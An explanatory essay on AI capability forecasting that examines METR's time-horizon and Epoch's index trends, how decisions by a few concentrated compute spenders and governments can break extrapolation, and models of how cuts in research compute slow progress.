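# Trends and choices in AI forecasting: how decisions by a few actors can defeat extrapolation

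## What does it mean to call a driver of AI progress exogenous or endogenous?

AI forecasting means trying to estimate how capable AI systems will be at a given date, or when they will reach a given capability. Most quantitative forecasts use trend extrapolation, which fits a curve to past measurements and extends it beyond the last one. The method has a good reputation in computing, where Gordon Moore's prediction about the density of components on a chip held up for more than 50 years, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes. A standing objection to using it for AI is that a small number of companies, investors and governments decide whether the work behind the curve continues, and a fitted curve leaves out their decisions.

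Events of late 2026 show the contrast. The research institute Epoch AI's index of model capability has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com. That same autumn Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed pre-training (the long first phase of training) of its next model from November to January to improve safety and guard the model against theft, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. A forecaster could easily extend the index to January from its past values, but could not have predicted the postponement from them.

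Whether that is a defect in the forecast depends on what the forecaster meant it to include. Forecasters can use the terms exogenous and endogenous to specify this, but the terms need something to apply to, so the measurements come first.

### The two measures

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025)

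 defined it as the time that people typically take over tasks which a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If t is the human time for a task, the fitted chance of success has the form 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

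A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, and an AI agent usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and success on individual tasks varies widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

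METR's latest measurements appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper found that task length had doubled every seven months since 2019, and the pace has picked up since 2024.

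Such figures are simple to extrapolate. With a starting horizon H and a doubling time d, the forecast after a time t is H × 2^(t/d). In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, started from a best measured horizon of about five hours and extrapolated at a little under two doublings a year to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40, a full working week. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours and her forecast already looked much too conservative, though METR has changed its tasks in the meantime.

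The time horizons themselves are far less certain than their growth rate. For that 12-hour model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up was real. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, a bias the check did not cover.

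The tasks may also not represent real work well. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the graph covers only software work. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Its November update added some tasks that call for judgment, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Inside OpenAI, agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is much less than a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that models reach 80% success on real tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times higher. The OpenAI figure includes his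 own adjustment for badly posed tasks, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, so the size of the gap is rough, though it seems hard to dispute that the gap is large.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the broader measure, combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score, above Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both at 166. A model's single score can combine results that vary a good deal by subject. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. It also gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, two points below the October figure, which is a difference of nearly two months of progress on the fitted line.

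The vertical axis raises a deeper worry. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may show which of two models is better without showing by how much. If so, a straight line on the index shows steady progress only in the index's own units. The index does agree with the 80% time horizon. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of that horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

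### Inside and outside the model

A quantity in a forecasting model is endogenous if the model calculates it from other quantities, and exogenous if the forecaster supplies it as an input. The terms describe the quantity's role in a particular model, not how freely or predictably people make the decisions that affect it.

Spending on computation can be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another, even when the decision behind it is the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models, describes "compute-centric" models, which project AI progress from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. Spending is exogenous if the forecaster specifies a path for investment and the model calculates the resulting capability. An economic model such as Epoch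 AI's GATE can instead make spending depend on what AI is expected to earn. In the simplest version, capability determines revenue, developers reinvest a share s of revenue, and the reinvested money buys more capability. Spending is now endogenous, but s is still exogenous, so the model does not explain a board's decision to double it. A broader model could explain that decision too, but it would usually still take some other decision as given.

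A head of government's refusal to regulate is normally exogenous to a forecasting model. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, President Trump disagreed, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. No equation linking chips, revenue and capability would predict his response. A political model might, since job losses or accidents could change voters' views, and voters could press the government to slow or speed up the work. Anthropic's postponement is also exogenous to Epoch's line, but a model in which more capable systems bring more security risk, and more risk makes developers cautious, could predict a postponement of that kind.

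The most contested driver at present is AI's contribution to AI research. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. That would be an endogenous driver in the strict sense, since AI's capability would be speeding up its own growth. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Either way, the feedback depends on someone continuing to approve the spending on computation. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents used about $2,400 of computation a day in October, at the prices outside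 customers pay, up from $1,500 in September.

The only explanatory variable in a pure time trend is the date, which stands in for everything that grew alongside it. The trend includes no decisions, exogenous or endogenous, so anyone who extends it assumes that people will keep making decisions as they did while the data accumulated. This is a stronger assumption than that nothing will change. If progress has depended on rapidly growing budgets, continuing the trend requires investors and boards to approve larger sums each year than they have ever approved before.

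### The objection in premises

Set out in steps, the objection to extrapolation runs:

1. The trend depends on inputs, chiefly computation, money and research work.
2. A few actors set the level of those inputs.
3. The trend does not fix what those actors choose.
4. Therefore the trend can break without any warning in its own data.

People disagree about which inputs the trend depends on, but few deny that it depends on inputs. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, more than to larger models, and doubts that another trillion dollars would extend the trend indefinitely. In his view, capability is less closely tied to spending, but it still depends on inputs, because the tools are inputs that people have to build.

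Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, rejects simple extrapolation for a reason unrelated to anyone's choices. He thinks it works for tasks that AI already does tolerably well but fails for tasks that it cannot yet do, which he would forecast from the human brain's resource needs. His alternative still depends on an exogenous input, the growth in the total computation that developers have used. He assumes that finding algorithms to match the brain will take a total somewhere between what they have already used (10^30 operations at the high end) and 10^45, with each power of ten equally likely. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithms by then. With tenfold growth, the chance is about 7%.

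People who expect rivals to fill any gap deny that a few actors set the inputs in the sense the argument needs. They can point to Epoch's finding that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. So a few firms may lead without being able to hold the field back for long.

Technological determinists deny that the trend leaves the actors' choices open. They argue that incentives determine what happens, because a chief executive who declined to build would lose the money, or the job, to someone who would. Investors' behaviour gives this some support, since they have put hundreds of billions of dollars into chips and data centres in the hope of continuing METR's curve. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He notes that a naive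 extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that designs its own successors) less than a year away, then adds, "The labs could choose to stop." Anthropic's delay shows that a developer can depart from its own schedule, but it is much weaker evidence that the whole industry can.

Forecasters who rely on trends can accept all three premises and still doubt that the conclusion matters much in practice. METR reports no sign of the exponential slowing, and an exponential fits its early data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. But METR also explains that this fit gives little reason to expect the trend to continue, because the left side of a logistic curve, which eventually flattens, looks like an exponential, and small differences in the early data yield very different ceilings. If forecasters can barely locate a gradual bend from past data, they can hardly use the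 same data to predict a decision that nobody has made yet.

### What Cotra's report left out

The word "exogenous" was central to an exchange about Cotra's earlier work. In 2020 she published a model, known as Bio Anchors, that forecasts transformative AI (AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution) largely from the growth of affordable computation. When she updated her timelines in 2022, a reader asked how regulation would affect them. In a reply, the reader quoted her report as not attempting to model "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". By that wording, Cotra had disclosed the omission, and the reader accepted that a conditional forecast isn't misleading if its author says upfront that it is conditional. The reader's complaint was that if regulation delayed AI by, say, 20 years, every timeline that assumed it away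 would look bad in hindsight for having left out one of the largest factors.

The reader thought such a delay feasible because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, governments had locked down much of the world in 2020, and Bertrand Russell's fear that only a world government could restrain nuclear weapons had not come true. Another participant answered that people tend not to react until it is too late, and that the pandemic response had weakened quickly once it became political. The reader replied that it had weakened in nearly every country, whatever the politics, and guessed that limits on manufacturing a technology last longer. Neither had much hope for regulation as a policy. The reader claimed only that people will probably try it, which is enough to complicate a forecast.

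The reader's reason for expecting regulation also makes it awkward to call regulation exogenous. Voters and officials would step in because AI was taking decisions away from them, so AI progress would cause the halt. A forecaster therefore can't treat the halt as independent of progress and apply a flat discount. Suppose a model that ignores halts gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by some year, and the chance of a halt lasting past that year is 20%. The corrected figure is 40% if halts occur at random, but 30% if they occur only in cases where progress was fast enough to have produced transformative AI by then.

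## Why does it matter that only a few actors decide?

Forecasters extend economic trends even though most of them depend on people's choices. Someone forecasting a country's electricity use doesn't need to know what any one household will do, because households that use more than expected roughly cancel out those that use less. AI's inputs come from a much smaller group. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a group that small, there may be nothing to cancel out one company's unexpected decision.

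### The actors

Five developers have the most computing power at the frontier. Computing power is usually measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The figure for Google DeepMind could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

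More computing power doesn't guarantee the best model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on its index of model performance. The top place on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

These five developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest probably goes to smaller developers, openly available models, and systems that recommend content or generate images. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, so what either can train depends partly on what those companies build.

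Four companies do most of the building. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compared the capital spending they planned for 2026 at the start of the year with their plans in late October:

| Company | January plan ($bn) | October plan ($bn) | Share of the October total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 30% |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 27% |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 23% |
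| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 19% |
| All four | 640 or more | 720–740 | |

These figures cover all of each company's capital spending, so some of the money is not for AI. The group may also be growing. SpaceX planned to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027 in its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

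The supply of chips depends on even fewer companies. Nvidia's designs account for most of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all rely on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said current supply plans will not be enough, according to Mint's *AI's Biggest Boom Set To Face Major Reality Check*. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that some customers are already eager to place orders for 2030.

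Governments decide which chips companies may export and what they may build. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, a share that has fallen while the United States has restricted chip exports. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Permits can matter as much as chips. Epoch AI reports that US federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, so an official who waives or requires a review can speed up or delay a project by years.

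### What they can decide

The most obvious choice is how much to spend. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computation in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI argues that investors who are unsure of the returns will increase spending in steps of perhaps tenfold, sell the resulting products and then decide whether to continue. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

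Between those steps, companies have less freedom than their annual budgets suggest. At the end of September Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. If a chief executive wanted to halve next year's budget, much of the money would already be promised. Plans for three or four years ahead are probably easier to change, and they matter more to a long-range forecast.

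Developers also choose which methods to pursue and how to divide their chips. In mid-2025, by outside estimates, Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Late that year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave frontier AI priority and promised its researchers "industry-leading levels of compute". OpenAI moved in the other direction. Research and training took a smaller share of its computation in 2025 than in 2024, about half, and the rest served customers. Such shifts can change research compute a good deal even if total spending stays on trend.

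They also decide when to train and release models. UA.News reports that, besides moving its next training run, Anthropic postponed the launch of some models and the full internal use of another. Delaying internal use can slow research without customers noticing, because staff use the models to build the next ones.

Developers also decide what to publish. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years, measured in electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it stopped publishing these figures, its capacity would not change, but forecasters would lose their best data series on any single developer.

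### The arithmetic of small numbers

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) shows how much a few large firms can move an economy, and the same algebra applies to AI's inputs. Suppose each actor supplies a share w of some total, such as annual spending on data centres, and its contribution in a given year differs from the forecast by a random percentage with standard deviation s. The total then differs from its forecast by the average of those percentages, weighted by share. If the actors' surprises are independent, the variance of that average is s² × H, where H is the sum of the squared shares, so its standard deviation is s × √H.

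With N actors of equal size, each share is 1/N, H is also 1/N, and the total varies by s/√N. If s is 20%, the total varies by 10% with four actors. With a thousand, it varies by only about 0.6%, and a forecaster can safely ignore them as individuals.

The four big spenders plan to spend nearly equal amounts. At the midpoints of their October plans, H is 0.26, which gives 10.1%, or about $74 billion on a total of $730 billion. With a thousand equal spenders, the figure would be under $5 billion. Adding SpaceX's $88 billion lowers the result only to 9.3%, so the exact boundary of the group matters little. The 20% is an assumption, but a plausible one, since the four companies raised their plans for the same year by roughly 10% to 21% between January and October.

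Gabaix points out that when a few large firms dominate, fluctuations are typically not normal, because the theorem that makes sums of many small surprises bell-shaped no longer applies. So the 10% doesn't imply that the total will fall at least that far short about one year in six, as it would under a normal distribution. If Amazon abandoned its plan, the total would drop by 30% at once. A forecaster should expect long quiet stretches and an occasional very large surprise, and a few quiet years are weak evidence that the large surprise won't come.

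Gabaix argued that the ups and downs of individual firms can move national output, because firm sizes are so unequal that these changes mostly fail to average out. If an economy had a million firms of equal size and each varied independently by 12% a year, output would vary by only 0.012%, far below the 1% or so that economists observe. This calculation had led economists to look for causes that hit every firm together, such as wars or inflation. In Gabaix's simulations of a million firms with a realistic spread of sizes, the same 12% typically moved output by 1.4%. In American data, he found that surprises at the 100 largest firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in output growth. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) used the same mechanism to help explain why smaller countries have more volatile economies.

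It is hard to separate a large firm's own surprises from the conditions around it, and Gabaix acknowledges that his estimate would mislead if a top firm were unusually sensitive to its industry's fortunes. But his algebra doesn't depend on that estimate, and it applies much more readily to AI than to the American economy. He measured firms' sales against national output and found that the square root of H was 5.3% for the United States in 2008, compared with about 51% for the four spenders.

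Surprises from the many teams and projects inside a giant company like Google seem to cancel out only partly, if at all. If a firm were made up of fully independent units, doubling its size would cut its percentage volatility by 29%. The data that Gabaix cites imply a cut of 11% at most, and possibly none. For AI budgets, the cut is probably near the low end of that range, since one board approves the whole sum and one chief executive can change the company's direction.

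The formula works for totals, such as total dollars, chips or computation. The frontier is the capability of the single best system, so if the leading developer drops out, the frontier falls only by that developer's lead over the next one.

### Copying rivals and replacing them

Actors in the same industry watch each other, so their surprises are unlikely to be independent. Let r be the correlation between any two of them. Each pair now adds a term to the variance, and together those terms come to s² × r × (1 − H). The variance of the total becomes s² × (r + (1 − r)H), which goes back to s²H when r is zero. With r at 0.5, four equal actors produce a total that varies by about 16% instead of 10%. The table applies both versions to the actual shares, again with s at 20%:

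| Input | H | Variation if r = 0 | Variation if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines (ASML alone) | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Planned 2026 capital spending of the four companies | 0.26 | 10.1% | 15.9% |
| Computation used by the five frontier developers, end of 2025 | 0.22 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| A thousand equal actors, for comparison | 0.001 | 0.6% | 14.1% |

The bottom row shows that with a correlation of 0.5, a thousand actors are almost as unstable as four. Concentration therefore matters to a forecaster mainly when actors make decisions for their own separate reasons. If they all do what the others do, their number hardly matters, and the danger comes from whatever they all respond to.

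It is hard to measure how strongly AI's big spenders move together. Gabaix found average correlations of only 0.02 to 0.07 between the growth rates of the 100 largest American firms, but the four AI companies seem more closely linked. All four raised their 2026 plans during the year, and with no cuts to offset the increases, the total rose by about 13%, roughly as much as a typical company's plan. They also face the same investors. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45 billion a year later, and the combined market value of the big technology companies fell by almost $900 billion after the latest results, as Finance.ua reports. If investors became unwilling to fund the gap, they would probably press all of these companies to cut spending at about the same time. Still, one year of shared optimism can't establish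 a value for r, and the increases may only reflect a tendency to announce cautious plans in January.

Firms can also move together because of something that happened at one of them. In a model that Gabaix describes, firms buy from one another and every surprise starts at a single firm, but the surprises spread, so over 90% of the variation in output looks like common movement. The AI investment boom is a plausible example. In Epoch AI's account, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set it off, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. An analyst looking only at 2023 spending would have seen it rise across the industry and could easily have missed that one company's product launch had started the rise.

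Rivals can also make the total steadier by taking up what another actor gives up, in which case r is negative. At −0.2, four equal actors produce a total that varies by 6.3%, and at −1/3 their surprises cancel completely. In 2026 SpaceX's AI business agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, to Anthropic. The price was up to $15 billion a year, which also covered part of a second site. Colossus 1 represented about half of the computing power the business had used at the end of 2025, but the chips stayed in use at a frontier developer. A shortage makes this kind of replacement easier. If a chip maker cancels an order while other customers are queuing for ASML's machines, the main effect is that another customer gets a machine sooner.

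The recent record fits some mixture of the two. According to Epoch AI, the largest data-centre companies have raised capital spending by a fairly steady 70% a year. That is smoother than one would expect if four companies were making large, independent changes to their plans. Either their individual surprises have been smaller than 20%, or some have offset each other. But Nvidia's sales reached that steady growth only after the jump of 2023, so the smooth period covers about three years and begins just after a very large surprise.

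A forecaster can't treat r as a fixed number, because it depends on why an actor changes course. If a developer stops training because of its own security problems, it frees up chips that its rivals would want. If it stops because customers no longer pay enough to cover its costs, its rivals probably have the same problem, and perhaps no one will want the chips. If a government limits every developer under its authority, r equals 1 among them, and the formula gives the full 20% regardless of the number of developers.

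## How far does a change in spending move the trend?

If the big companies spend 10% less than a forecaster expected, they will buy fewer chips, but AI systems won't necessarily be 10% less capable. The effect may take years to appear, and in the meantime developers may find better algorithms or take chips from other work. To estimate how a change in spending affects capability, a forecaster needs a model of how research compute leads to better AI systems. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple one for METR's time horizon.

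### From research compute to the time horizon

The model starts from an equation that makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the computation used to train a model, and A is an algorithmic multiplier. When A doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the computation. F can be any smooth function.

A second equation governs A. It comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on research and economic growth, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives it in this form:

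growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here θ is a constant and E is research effort, which Whitfill and colleagues equate with the computation used for experiments. λ controls how much faster algorithms improve when a developer runs more experiments, and β controls how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms get better.

If E grows at a steady rate, the extra experiments speed up algorithmic progress, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. The two effects balance once A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that at current growth rates A gets most of the way there within months, so they ignore the adjustment period. In this model algorithmic progress depends entirely on spending, whereas forecasters often count it as a separate source of improvement that would continue if spending slowed.

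Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at γ times the combined growth rates of C and A. If a developer splits its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow at the rate of the total, and

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

The horizon and research compute have both grown at steady rates, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

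The estimates are reasonably consistent with the data. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training computation gives a horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same. They take λ/β to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. The horizon should then grow about 0.9 times as fast as research compute, and in OpenAI's data from 2018 to 2025 the two grew at nearly the same rate.

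For a forecast that reaches many years ahead, a decision that lowers the growth rate of research compute matters much more than a one-time cut. Research compute that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year. At half that growth rate, it would grow 1.8-fold. If a developer instead halved its research compute once and then returned to the old growth rate, the model implies that every later milestone would arrive about seven months late, the time that research compute takes to double, but the slope of the trend would not change.

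Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. A working month is 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. With a doubling time of four months, AI systems would reach that horizon in about 15 months. If the growth of research compute halved at the start of that period, the doubling time would become eight months and the wait would be about 30 months. The wait would be slightly shorter, about 27 months with β at 1, if algorithmic progress kept some of its momentum after the slowdown.

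Uncertainty about the starting point matters about as much. Starting from 66 hours, the top of METR's confidence interval for that model, AI systems would reach a working month in under 11 months even with the slower growth. Starting from 5 hours, the bottom of the interval, they would need 20 months with the faster growth.

### Testing the model

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of training computation. They chose two model families that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

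They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. If the horizon rose with computation at exactly the same rate everywhere, the shared slope would account for all the remaining variation, and R² would be 1. The actual R² was 0.906.

The largest models have shorter horizons than a straight-line fit predicts. This may be partly because Meta trained Llama 3.1 models of every size on the same text, so they differ in how efficiently they used their computation. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's training computation with the minimum needed to reach the same training loss (the error that training tries to reduce). This raised R² to 0.949, but some of the shortfall remained, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

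The test also covers only half of the model. The algorithms are the same within each family by design, so the results can't be used to tell whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. That claim rests on theory and two nearly straight historical trend lines, which would also fit anything else that grew steadily over the same years. OpenAI's staff, for example, has grown about 1.6-fold a year. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the second equation, they found that halving the growth of research compute while hiring continued would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

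Their model also gives an estimate of about 3.5-fold a year for algorithmic progress, which closely matches earlier work. The agreement is weak support because the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* provides better support. Epoch found that three algorithmic improvements that don't depend on scale together cut the computation a small model needed by a factor of about 3.5. Improvements that do depend on scale can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only for developers with enough computation to benefit. If that pattern holds, slower spending would hold back the gains even from algorithms that researchers had already discovered.

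The model's most serious weakness is how it treats AI's own work on AI. In the model, only experiments improve algorithms, so a million AI systems doing research would add nothing unless they had more chips to run experiments on. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model would stop working once such an acceleration began.

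Researchers disagree about whether a software intelligence explosion could begin. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the need for compute-heavy experiments among the strongest objections to the idea. The disagreement is mainly about whether research labour can replace research compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this in two ways and finds that labour replaces compute easily in the baseline version but not in one built around experiments at the frontier.

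Recent data fit a strictly proportional model poorly. If the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four, the model implies that research compute now grows eightfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. But OpenAI's computing capacity in gigawatts has only about tripled each year, and the share used for research has fallen. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but probably not enough to make up the difference. METR likewise found that progress at Anthropic had sped up without faster growth in training computation. The faster pace could come from AI's help with research, or from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which developers began to use much more in 2024. If reinforcement learning is the cause, the pace may fall back, because reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than total training computation once it accounts for most of that total.

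### OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computation up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing after 2030 at the 2029–2030 rate, and that the computation each dollar buys would keep increasing as it had since 2018. On those assumptions, OpenAI's research compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

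The slowdown delays the date at which AI completes one-month tasks with 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the same milestone arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens in the slow years. A forecaster could therefore ignore the slowdown when predicting 2027, but not when predicting 2035.

If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are much longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as computation rises, the curve fits those data slightly better (R² of 0.972), and the delay to one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. They therefore treat their main forecast of the delay as a lower bound if returns to computation are diminishing.

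The forecast's dates are already out of date. It extends a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, which would put a 12-hour horizon around the start of 2027, but by METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 reached that length in early 2026. The spending plan is also more than a year old, and OpenAI can easily depart from its projections for 2029. The method can still be used with newer inputs. Whitfill and colleagues released a web tool that turns any path of computation or spending into a path for the time horizon, so forecasters can make a conditional forecast for each plan under discussion.

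The tool takes total research compute as its input, so it assumes that a developer keeps dividing that compute in the same way. But OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, even as the company's total research compute grew. Whitfill and colleagues think the resulting error is probably small, but their estimate that training uses about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute suggests it could matter. Their equations imply that if OpenAI doubled that share without buying more chips, the horizon would lengthen by about 30%, even after allowing for fewer experiments. OpenAI could double the share only a few times before training used all of its research compute.

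### A tenfold cut

A government cap or a loss of funding could cut research compute much more sharply than a change of plan. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, suits this case better because it includes AI's contribution to research. In simulations with a modified version, a tenfold cut in research compute slowed progress by a median factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

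How far a change in spending moves the trend depends mostly on two quantities, as a short derivation shows. K is the effective training computation a developer has built up, which stands for the capability of its best model. Each year the developer adds T × A to K, where T is the raw computation it spends on training and A is the efficiency of its algorithms. Progress, measured as the growth rate of K, is T × A / K. Algorithms improve at the rate R / A^b, where R is research effort and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

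If T stays fixed, the growth of K gradually settles at the growth rate of A. Setting the two rates equal gives:

A^(1+b) = R × K / T

Now compare a developer that has kept all its research compute with one that has lost nine tenths of it, at the moment when each reaches the same capability K. The cut divides T by 10 and R by some smaller number r. By the equation above, the developer with fewer chips needs algorithms that are (10/r)^(1/(1+b)) times as efficient to reach the same K. Its research is slower by a factor of r because it has less to work with, and by a further (10/r)^(b/(1+b)) because it has already used up more of the easy ideas. Multiplying the two factors gives the overall slowdown N:

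N = r^(1/(1+b)) × 10^(b/(1+b))

With r at 4 and b at 1, N is 2 × 3.16, or about 6.3. If ideas don't get harder to find at all, b is zero and the slowdown is just r. If they get harder extremely quickly, N approaches 10. Other values give:

| | r = 2.5 | r = 4 | r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| b = 1 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| b = 2 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 8.4 |

The value of r is partly guesswork. The model's builders asked AI researchers how much more they could achieve with ten times the computation for experiments, and settled on about 2.5 times as much. A cut probably does more damage than this estimate implies, because it also removes computation that runs AI research agents, and extra staff can't easily make up for lost experiments. If AI did all the research, losing chips would also mean losing researchers, and r might be nearer 6.

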